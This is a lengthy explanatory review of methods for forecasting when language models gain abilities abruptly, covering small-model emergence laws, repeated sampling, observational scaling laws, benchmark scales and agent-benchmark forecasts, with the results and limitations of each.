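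In composition theory, a model can have the component skills and still fail to combine them, so a good alarm also needs evidence of combination. Howe's second sign provides this by detecting the first traces of the composite ability. In the original language, those traces alone did not predict timing (rank correlation −0.03). A forecaster would need both a known component and a measure sensitive enough to detect progress while ordinary scores are still at chance.

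Other internal signals did worse. Howe also analysed 466 training runs that showed grokking, where a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right. One signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a planned confirmation it raised false alarms and mostly detected the experimenter's own changes to training. In one group of arithmetic networks, no method could keep false alarms below 5%, because networks that would never generalise appeared to make more progress than those that would.

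These results come from a single-author preprint. Howe ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card and registered the predictions in a personal public repository, not with a third party. Nobody else has reported a replication. The models were tiny, and researchers already understood how induction works. Howe acknowledges three obstacles to using the method on a frontier model. Nobody knows the precursor for most abilities, a developer trains only one model at that scale, and there are no blocked models for measuring false alarms. The method could give useful warning of an ability whose mechanism is already known from smaller models, but it can't predict which unfamiliar ability will come next.

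### Runs that differ only by chance

Howe's 30 runs all learned induction within a fairly narrow range of steps. For other abilities, chance can decide whether a run succeeds at all. Zhao and colleagues, whose retrained Qwen models split into two groups on MMLU, found a similar split when they trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule and a shortcut based on word order. Most of the 80 runs with six-layer models learned the correct rule and got every test example right, while some learned the shortcut and got every one wrong.

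In the Qwen experiment, the training loss, which developers usually watch, did not show which runs had succeeded. It formed a single smooth cluster across seeds, even though the loss on MMLU answers was clearly split.

This makes a jump between model sizes hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 42% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a jump. There is a 28% chance that both fail, and a 12% chance that only the smaller one succeeds.

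Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold. In their long-addition experiments, single-layer models never handled numbers longer than those in training, however wide the models were. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models were large enough, though most runs at those sizes still failed. A few successes among many small runs could therefore give early warning of an ability that typical runs don't yet have. This would help with frontier models only if small models are a good guide to large ones.

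### Language models as forecasters

Forecasters could also give the problem to a language model, which can read the training code and settings as well as the curve and may have learned how training usually goes. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 682 real training runs. Each model received the first 20% of a run, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of its code, and predicted the rest.

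The researchers scored each forecast against the rule of repeating the last observed value. A skill score of 0 means the forecast was no better than that rule, 1 means it was perfect, and 0.66 means its typical error was about a third of the rule's.

| Curve to forecast | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mostly rewards, in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
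| Mixed curves from sparsely logged community runs | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Progress of a single AI research agent | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The strongest models forecast loss and reward curves clearly better than a baseline that repeats the last observed value. They lost this advantage on curves that track the best score an individual research agent has achieved so far. Of the four kinds of curve, these are the closest to an abrupt jump, because they stay flat for long periods and then step upwards. According to Zhao, Li and colleagues, the models predicted gains that never came during the flat stretches. These predictions were effectively false alarms. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and settings made its errors 27% larger.

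Forecasts improved when a model could read several agents' runs on the same task together. From the first 20% of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the median final score with a skill of 0.33, although a simple statistical method did equally well. It was better at ranking tasks by how much scores would still improve, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This matches the results on random seeds, since the timing of one run's next step may be mostly luck while the average over many runs is more regular.

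Sudden failures in training were also hard to predict. The best monitor caught only 41% of failing runs when allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. This excludes a monitor based on the same measure the researchers had used to label many of the failures.

The language models forecast much better when they knew about a change that had not yet taken effect. Zhao, Li and colleagues trained 72 small models, and in half of them the code froze some of the parameters after the part of the curve that the forecasters could see. Told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would finish with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the time was right for only 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098 nats, and the actual rise was 0.116 nats. Frontier developers have this kind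 of information about their own training plans, but outside forecasters usually don't.

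## How far ahead can small models show what larger ones will do?

Forecasters can experiment on small models even if they don't know which skills a task needs or what forms inside a model before it learns them. If the small models seem to score at chance, forecasters can look for more information by fine-tuning them on the task, which makes scores start to rise at a smaller scale, or by sampling so many answers that very rare successes show up.

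### Fine-tuning to bring the rise forward

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on a task and plotted accuracy against pretraining loss. As with few-shot prompting, accuracy stayed flat and then rose, but the rise began at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model. Using more fine-tuning examples shifted the rise further. The team reasoned that a forecaster could measure this shift at several amounts of data and work backwards to the emergence point of a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt.

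They describe each curve as a line with one bend:

Perf = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Perf is the score on the task, L is the model's pretraining loss and E is the loss at the emergence point. While L is above E, the middle term is zero and the score stays at its floor, B. Once L drops below E, the score rises by A for each further nat of improvement. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, through the emergence law:

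E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

k sets the size of the shift, α sets how the shift curves as the data grow, and C is the emergence point with a single example, because log(1) is zero. With natural logarithms and the invented values k = 0.001, α = 3 and C = 1.8, the emergence point would be at a loss of 2.58 with 10,000 examples, 1.99 with 300 and 1.80 with five.

Snell and colleagues fit A, B, k, α and C jointly to the scores from all the fine-tuning runs, giving more weight to runs with little data. They then set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt, which was between five and seven. This is a long extrapolation, because the smallest useful fine-tuning sets often had a few hundred examples. The fit can also include the checkpoints' scores without fine-tuning, which are all near chance but are evidence that emergence hasn't happened yet. Including them requires one more parameter, Δ,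 because fine-tuning raises the floor slightly by teaching the model trivial regularities. On GSM8K, for example, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

The researchers estimated a range of emergence points using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples many combinations of parameter values and draws those that fit the data well more often. Each of the 100,000 draws implies an emergence point, and the interval covers the middle 90% of these points. The sampler produced very implausible values until the researchers tuned a setting called the temperature, which controls how strongly a poor fit counts against a draw. The width of the intervals therefore depends partly on the temperature they chose. They also checked the intervals by refitting the law to 1,000 random resamples of the data, which gave broadly similar results.

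### The test on OpenLLaMA

For each task, Snell and colleagues fitted the law to six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, then checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion versions. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The 3-billion model scored at or very close to chance on all four, while the larger models scored above chance by the end of training. A forecast counted as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the actual emergence point.

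| Benchmark | Forecast loss at emergence | Actual loss | 90% interval | Longest lead, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9× |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9× |

All four forecasts fell within the 0.1-nat tolerance, with errors between 0.003 and 0.064 nats. But that tolerance is fairly generous. In Meta's LLaMA 2 series, the loss fell by 0.1 nats between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models, which were trained on the same amount of data. If OpenLLaMA improves at a similar rate, a forecast could pass and still be wrong about the compute by a factor of 2.6.

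The intervals did worse than the point forecasts. On MMLU and CoLA, the actual emergence point fell outside the 90% interval, and on GSM8K the best-fit forecast fell just outside its own 90% interval. If the intervals contained the actual point 90% of the time, two or more of the four intervals would miss only about 5% of the time. Emergence came later than forecast on MMLU and earlier on CoLA, so there is no obvious bias to correct.

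To measure how far ahead the law could forecast, the researchers removed the latest checkpoints one at a time and refitted it. On MMLU, they could still forecast emergence from models trained with about 10²² FLOPs, while the first model past the emergence point had used about 5 × 10²². But 10 of the 16 fits with checkpoints removed missed by more than 0.1 nats. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast failed after they removed just one checkpoint.

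The GSM8K lead depends on disregarding one failed forecast. The forecast succeeded without the last one, two or four checkpoints, but narrowly failed without the last three. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, which is plausible because the error was 0.110 nats. Still, a forecaster who trusted only an unbroken run of successes would have had a lead of about 1.3 times, since the latest checkpoint in that run had been trained on three times as much text.

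The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. The researchers drew two random samples at each data size, and the CommonsenseQA forecast was off by 1.557 nats using only the first and by 0.035 using only the second. A forecaster would notice the larger error, because the forecast would put emergence either at a loss the models had long since passed or at one implausibly close to zero. Smaller errors are harder to notice. Little about the CoLA forecast made without the last two checkpoints showed that it was wrong, but it was off by 0.165 nats, and only one draw in 20 came within 0.098 nats of the truth.

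Finally, Snell and colleagues made a forecast that nobody could check. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, LLaMA 2 scored 0.04% with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% with 70 billion. They used these results to forecast emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion using the resampling method. Training a 325-billion model on the same amount of data would take 4.6 times the compute of the 70-billion one. The forecast applies only to a larger LLaMA 2 trained on Meta's data, which may have contained relatively little code, so nobody can test it on other companies' models.

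Even a correct forecast of this kind gives only the emergence point, because the researchers didn't try to predict performance accurately beyond the bend.

### Later work with small models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the emergence law. Later papers raise a problem for it, because Snell and colleagues had only one training run at each model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten Pythia runs per size, differing only in random seed. The same ability appeared at different points in different runs, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. All ten runs learned a simple repetition task at 160 and 410 million parameters. An emergence law fitted to one run may therefore fit other runs less well.

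Other small-model methods predict further ahead but need more information about the task. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) used models with at most 1 billion parameters to predict the reasoning scores of models with up to 32 billion. They measured how well the small model predicts a correct worked solution, giving more weight to the parts that matter most for the task. The solutions came from frontier models, so the method as built needs a model that can already do the task. Their main aim was to help developers choose training data, not to forecast when an ability will appear.

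In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those they fitted, with an average error of two percentage points. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance is zero. But they fitted it only to models that scored at least five points above chance, after the ability had emerged. OpenAI reported predicting GPT-4's performance on some programming problems across a larger gap, about a thousandfold in compute, but again only after the ability had emerged.

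Scaling trends often fail even when models score above chance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the histories of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. That average doesn't show how well the network predicts a task that stays at chance and then jumps. One of its inputs is earlier accuracy scores, which would stay near chance until the jump.

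Forecasts also depend on how well the small models are tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. With four combinations of settings at each size, they could not see the smooth relation between scale and loss. They needed 256 to estimate it accurately, because small models are far more sensitive to these settings than large ones. They also warn that small errors compound when loss is extrapolated. They treat equal loss as a sign of equal capability only if the pretraining data stay the same, and frontier developers probably change their data from one generation to the next.

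### Turning a compute lead into months

A lead in compute becomes a lead in time once the forecaster knows how fast developers scale up:

months = 12 × log(lead) / log(annual growth in compute)

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fourfold lead in compute equals about ten months and a twofold lead about five. The best cases on the four benchmarks range from 11 months on MMLU to just under five on CommonsenseQA. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is four- to sixfold, so a fourfold lead could equal nine months to a year. Compute growth could also slow, because training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If the other sources of growth continued at the same pace, a fourfold lead would then equal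 13 months.

Running the fine-tuning experiments takes up some of this time, leaving less for preparation. The calculation also assumes that compute grows smoothly, but developers release models in steps. If a company's next model uses ten times the compute of its last, a forecast made from the last model with a fourfold lead won't reach the next one. The company could make another forecast from checkpoints during the next model's training run. Compute builds up roughly evenly within a run, so a fourfold lead would allow a forecast a quarter of the way through, leaving 67 days in a 90-day run.

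Post-training is a bigger problem for the conversion. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that training early models to reason improved their performance on three science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. That increase is more than twice the longest lead Snell and colleagues achieved. At the usual rate of growth it would take 17 months, but a developer can add reasoning to a model it has already pretrained. A model could therefore succeed at a task within weeks of a forecast that put it ten months away.

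Total compute can even fall while capability rises. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Including post-training compute wouldn't solve the problem, because different kinds of compute yield different amounts of improvement. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

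The conversion probably works best for tasks that developers can't easily grade automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Many dangerous cyber tasks can also be checked automatically, by testing whether the exploit works.

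Better pretraining methods also shorten the lead. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit concerned with AI risk), estimates that the compute needed for a given capability will fall about 20-fold over a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. If frontier developers got the full benefit while also scaling up fivefold in the same year, a fourfold lead would last between two and seven months. But the estimate measures how much less compute others need to catch up with existing abilities, and progress at the frontier may be slower.

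### Counting rare successes

The second method, PassUntil, measures very low success rates without changing the model. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* uses it to sample answers to a question until r of them are correct. If that takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at about 100,000 samples.

With r = 1, this estimate is too high on average, because a lucky early success raises it more than a long wait lowers it. For a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is about 4.7%. The bias affects the estimates for both the small models and the larger model being predicted, so comparing them is still informative, but the absolute rates may be too high.

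The researchers derived a formula for how the rate should grow. If every token in the answer gets easier according to the usual power law, the success rate is

P = exp(−c · N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α depend on the task. Plotting log(−log P) against log N then gives a straight line that a forecaster can extend. They fitted it to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of a 2.4-billion model, first with one curve per task and then with a separate curve for each question. For questions the small models almost never answered correctly, they also used the loss on the right answer.

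| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast, one curve per task | Forecast, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval programming problems, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The abstract highlights the 0.05% deviation in the first row. On Emoji Movie, where models guess a film from emojis, the more detailed method was off by 19%, worse than the simple one. That is still a good forecast for a success rate of about one in 400.

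However, the lead was only about seven months if training compute grows fivefold a year. The 2.4-billion-parameter model took about 2.6 times the compute of the 1.5-billion one, because the amount of training text grew with model size. None of the forecasts involved a jump, since the larger model still failed at least 94% of the time. The method also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect.

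Repeated sampling can also show how likely a model is to succeed given many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to predict success over up to 1,000 attempts from an average budget of 1 to 100 samples per problem. Krajewski and colleagues predict how HumanEval results change with both more training compute and more attempts.

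*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that such predictions always depend on assumptions about the problems nobody has seen solved. Suppose an evaluator tries each problem once and the model solves 1% of them. If the model has a 1% chance on every problem, 100 attempts at each would solve about 63% of them. But if it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, 100 attempts at each would still solve only 1%. Testing more problems once each wouldn't tell these cases apart, but trying each problem several times would help.

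### When the task needs several skills

Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when a model has to combine many skills, as an agent does. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the emergence point. It might speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later, or bring out an ability the model already has. Two findings favour the second explanation. Even rank-1 LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a very simple change in each block of parameters, moved the MMLU emergence point about as far as full fine-tuning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms instead of building new ones. If so, fine-tuning could reveal a nearly finished ability but would be of little use for forecasting one that still lacks a component.

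Okawa and colleagues found a failure of this kind in their coloured-shapes model. In their training data, the only blue objects were small triangles (again taking the small circle as red). The model learned to associate blue with triangles and drew small triangles when asked for blue circles. They then tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model on additional classes. According to their text, the model kept wrongly drawing triangles, and adding the missing blue circles overwrote what it had learned about other classes. The figure caption describes only one added class and a failure to change size, so the details are uncertain.

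This is weak evidence about language models. The shapes model had seen only four kinds of object, while a pretrained language model has been trained on most concepts in many combinations and is less likely to treat two of them as inseparable. The shapes model had also learned something false, which is different from not having learned a skill yet. Yuan's experiment with string functions is more relevant because reinforcement learning taught a language model to combine functions, while fine-tuning barely helped. However, GSM8K and APPS both require several steps, and fine-tuning moved the emergence point on both.

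Composition poses a different problem for forecasts based on repeated sampling. The PassUntil researchers proved that if each step of a task improves according to their formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the easy steps drive the early gains and the hardest step limits the later ones. A straight-line forecast would then predict success too early. But on five of the eight tasks they tested that were based on unusual patterns in the prompt, progress sped up as models grew, so a straight-line forecast would predict success too late. Combining steps that each follow the formula can't produce that acceleration.

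*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that models scored near zero on its benchmark until about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and then improved suddenly. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how the five best would do on every intermediate step but not on the last one, even though that step was simple division in one group of questions. The researchers suspect that errors from the earlier steps had accumulated.

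An emergence law can err in either direction, depending on how fine-tuning affects the missing ability to combine skills. If fine-tuning can't supply that ability, the emergence point will hardly move, and the forecaster may conclude that the task is far off just before a developer adds the right post-training. If fine-tuning supplies it too easily, the forecaster may predict a capability that ordinary pretraining would never produce, a false alarm that the four benchmarks couldn't have revealed.

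## How well do trends across many existing models predict jumps?

Small-model experiments take work, and the results may hold for only one family of models. It is easier to use the many models that developers have already released. Most have public scores on standard benchmarks, so a forecaster can plot performance on a hard task against those scores and extend the curve to stronger models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed this method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*.

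### One scale for many models

Training compute is a poor guide to capability across developers. In Ruan's data, the open model BLOOM took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs to train and scored 31% on MMLU. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 58% with about a seventeenth of that compute, not counting the compute Microsoft used to generate training text.

Ruan and colleagues therefore built a scale from the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the HumanEval programming problems. A base model has had pretraining but no further training to follow instructions. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes.

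They then applied principal component analysis to this table. The method finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, then a second that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%, so three numbers describe a model almost as well as its eight scores do. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

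Three equations connect these numbers to benchmarks, compute and a harder task. A model's score B on a standard benchmark is a weighted sum of its three capability measures:

B ≈ γ₁S₁ + γ₂S₂ + γ₃S₃

Within a family, each capability measure rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C:

S ≈ θ · log(C) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. For the first component, this line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family.

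The third equation gives the success rate Y on the hard task:

log(Y / (1 − Y)) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and the weights on the right side are the same for every family. The success rate therefore follows a logistic curve, which is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. Raising the right side by 1 increases a model's success rate from 1% to 2.7%, or from 50% to 73%. Steady growth in general capability can therefore produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

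A forecaster can skip the second equation and predict performance on the hard task directly from benchmark scores. This is useful for commercial models, whose training compute is usually secret.

### Tasks once called emergent

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei's team had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that because many models under the original limit already had near-perfect scores.

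The forecasts followed the rise in the stronger models, and their mean squared error was much lower than that of forecasts from compute alone. The researchers also varied the cut-off and tried a rule that held out models by their accuracy on the task. Forecasts from the capability measures had much lower overall error in seven of eight comparisons. They were less accurate in predicting when models would learn to write words in the phonetic alphabet, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill.

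Ruan and colleagues describe the 47 models they fitted as only slightly above chance. The table gives more exact values, calculated from their published formulas. Compute here means the amount a Llama 2 model would need for the same capability.

| Task | Predicted score at the cut-off | Compute at which the score reaches 10% | Extra compute to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 9% | 9 × 10²² | 160× |
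| Persian questions | 2% | 5 × 10²³ | 80× |
| Three-digit subtraction | 16% | 1.7 × 10²² | 6× |
| Two-digit multiplication | 18% | 1.0 × 10²² | 95× |

On both arithmetic tasks, scores had begun to rise well before the cut-off. A model family that uses compute more efficiently than Llama 2 would have scored even higher at that point. The Persian question task comes closest to a forecast from models that predate the jump, but Ruan and colleagues warn that its confidence interval may be wide because so few models scored above chance.

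The last column also shows that only subtraction has an abrupt jump. It needs a sixfold increase in compute, which a developer could make in one model generation. The other tasks need 80 to 160 times more compute, which would probably take several generations. Ruan and colleagues argue that earlier studies had too few models to tell a smooth rise from a sudden jump.

### The preregistered test

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas so that others could check them against future models. By September they had tested them on 20 new models from eight families, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with over 400 times as much compute as the main cut-off for models used in the fitting. The predictions for the emergent tasks were accurate. Those for GSM8K with plain prompts were a bit off, in the researchers' words, but still better than predictions from compute.

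This is stronger evidence than most forecasting methods have, but it doesn't show that the method gives advance warning. The researchers fixed the formulas in advance, but then entered the new models' own benchmark scores, so nobody could have made those forecasts before the developers had trained and tested the models. Evaluators can still use the method to decide which new models deserve an expensive test, such as a long simulated cyberattack.

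In their headline result on agents, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from the results of weaker models. They held out the top 10% of models on each, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The forecasts were close, even though the held-out models scored more than 10% higher than the others. But the forecasts relied on GPT-4's known scores on standard benchmarks, and the test covered too few models to give a good estimate of the typical error. When the researchers held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

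### Predicting a model before training

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) designed *Sloth*, short for "skills scaling laws", to make predictions before a developer trains the model. They assume that a few underlying skills determine benchmark scores, and that each skill grows with the number of parameters, s, and the number of training tokens, t:

skill = α + β₁ log(s) + β₂ log(t) + β₃ log(s) log(t)

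All families share the same β values and differ only in α, which measures how efficiently a family turns resources into skill. A forecaster can therefore estimate a family's α from one small model and calculate the skills of a much larger one. These skills are statistical summaries rather than the atomic skills of composition theory, and the formula adds them where the product rule would multiply them.

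Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 model families, but used only the smallest model from the family they wanted to predict. The method's average errors were generally similar to or lower than those of rival formulas. They also predicted Llama 3 70B's performance on HumanEval without using that model to fit the curve, and they describe the accuracy as decent.

Three skills fitted the data best. The skill labeled "reasoning" depended mainly on model size, while "knowledge" depended on both size and the amount of training text. "Instruction following" improved most when developers trained models to follow instructions.

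Sloth usually still needs one model from the family, and Polo and colleagues say it may fail on a model very different from those in its data. The first model trained by a new method would probably be that different.

### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Models from different years have rarely taken the same tests, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale:

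score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the rise. The logistic function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

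On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and Ho and colleagues extended that line to October 2028. The first year of the forecast can be checked against Epoch's index. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on that index, so 0.55 units is roughly 13 points. The index rose at 15 or 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the top of the forecast range. The conversion is approximate because Epoch refits the index as new results come in.

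Predicting a jump on one benchmark is much harder, because the forecaster also needs to know the benchmark's difficulty and steepness. Suppose the best model scores 1%. If the steepness, a, is 10, the model is 0.46 units short of a 50% score, which is about ten months of progress at the historical rate. If a is 2, it is 2.3 units short, or about four years. When every model scores close to zero, small errors in the scores can hide the difference between these two curves.

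Ho and colleagues recognise this problem. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. Forecasts for those benchmarks would tend to be too late. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, was among the hardest in their ranking. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had corrected and shortened the problem set in the meantime, so the two results aren't fully comparable.

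ARC-AGI-3 shows how steeply benchmark scores can rise. If scores on the Standard harness follow a logistic curve, the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra implies that scores go from 10% to 90% over about six index points, or five months at the current trend. Nobody could have estimated that steepness from the scores available in the spring.

### Agent forecasts that have come due

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to predict the best benchmark score at a given time. Each starts from either training compute or release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly, while others first predict a general measure, either the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers.

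They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next one. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Direct | Through Elo rating | Through first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute when combined with a general measure, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training methods. A forecast from dates alone can also be made in advance, since it doesn't require the future model's scores. But there were few frontier models in each group, and some test periods were only two months long. The test also used question-answering benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the method works for agents.

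Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo rating to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They made a low forecast assuming the simple software they had built to run the models, and a high forecast assuming the best publicly known agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with the simple software and 62% with the best public agent.

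| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; an expert scores 1) | 0.73 | none |

Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six points below the high forecast and 27 above the low one. The trend gave a reasonable idea of what well-built agents would achieve, but the two forecasts were 33 points apart, so the result was always likely to fall between them. Pimpale and colleagues had expected reasoning models to make their forecasts too cautious, which seems true only of the low forecast.

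Faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that the tests for at least 59.4% of these problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, whereas the forecast curve assumed that models could reach 100%. A model could score higher if it had seen the expected solutions in training, which the audit found had happened for some problems.

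The researchers also forecast when agents would reach 90% on Cybench and the expert level on RE-Bench. Their central estimate for both was December 2026. The 95% interval for RE-Bench runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help anyone prepare.

None of this tests the method on an abrupt jump. Models could already solve a third or more of the SWE-bench problems when Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast.

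### Probability on the wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified a source of unpredictability specific to multiple-choice tests. The paper is a follow-up to the mirage paper, and its team included all three of the earlier paper's researchers. They tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's score followed its training compute.

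A model can be scored by the probability it gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Counting only the probability on the listed options, as multiple-choice scoring does, reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong grades reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

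Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%. It will now choose that answer if the most likely wrong option stays at 3%, but not if that option rises to 5%. A forecaster who can predict only the probability of the correct answer can't tell which will happen.

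Switching to a continuous metric can remove a jump from the graph without making scores easier to predict. The Brier score made some jumps disappear in the mirage paper, but here it tracked compute no more closely than the probabilities on the listed options did.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options, since those change with scale too. The problem is less severe for a whole benchmark than for a single question, because averaging over many questions cancels out some of the fluctuations. Observational scaling laws benefit from averaging twice, in the benchmark scores and in the components that combine those scores.

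### Tasks without a usable trend

Lourie and colleagues found a predictable trend on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

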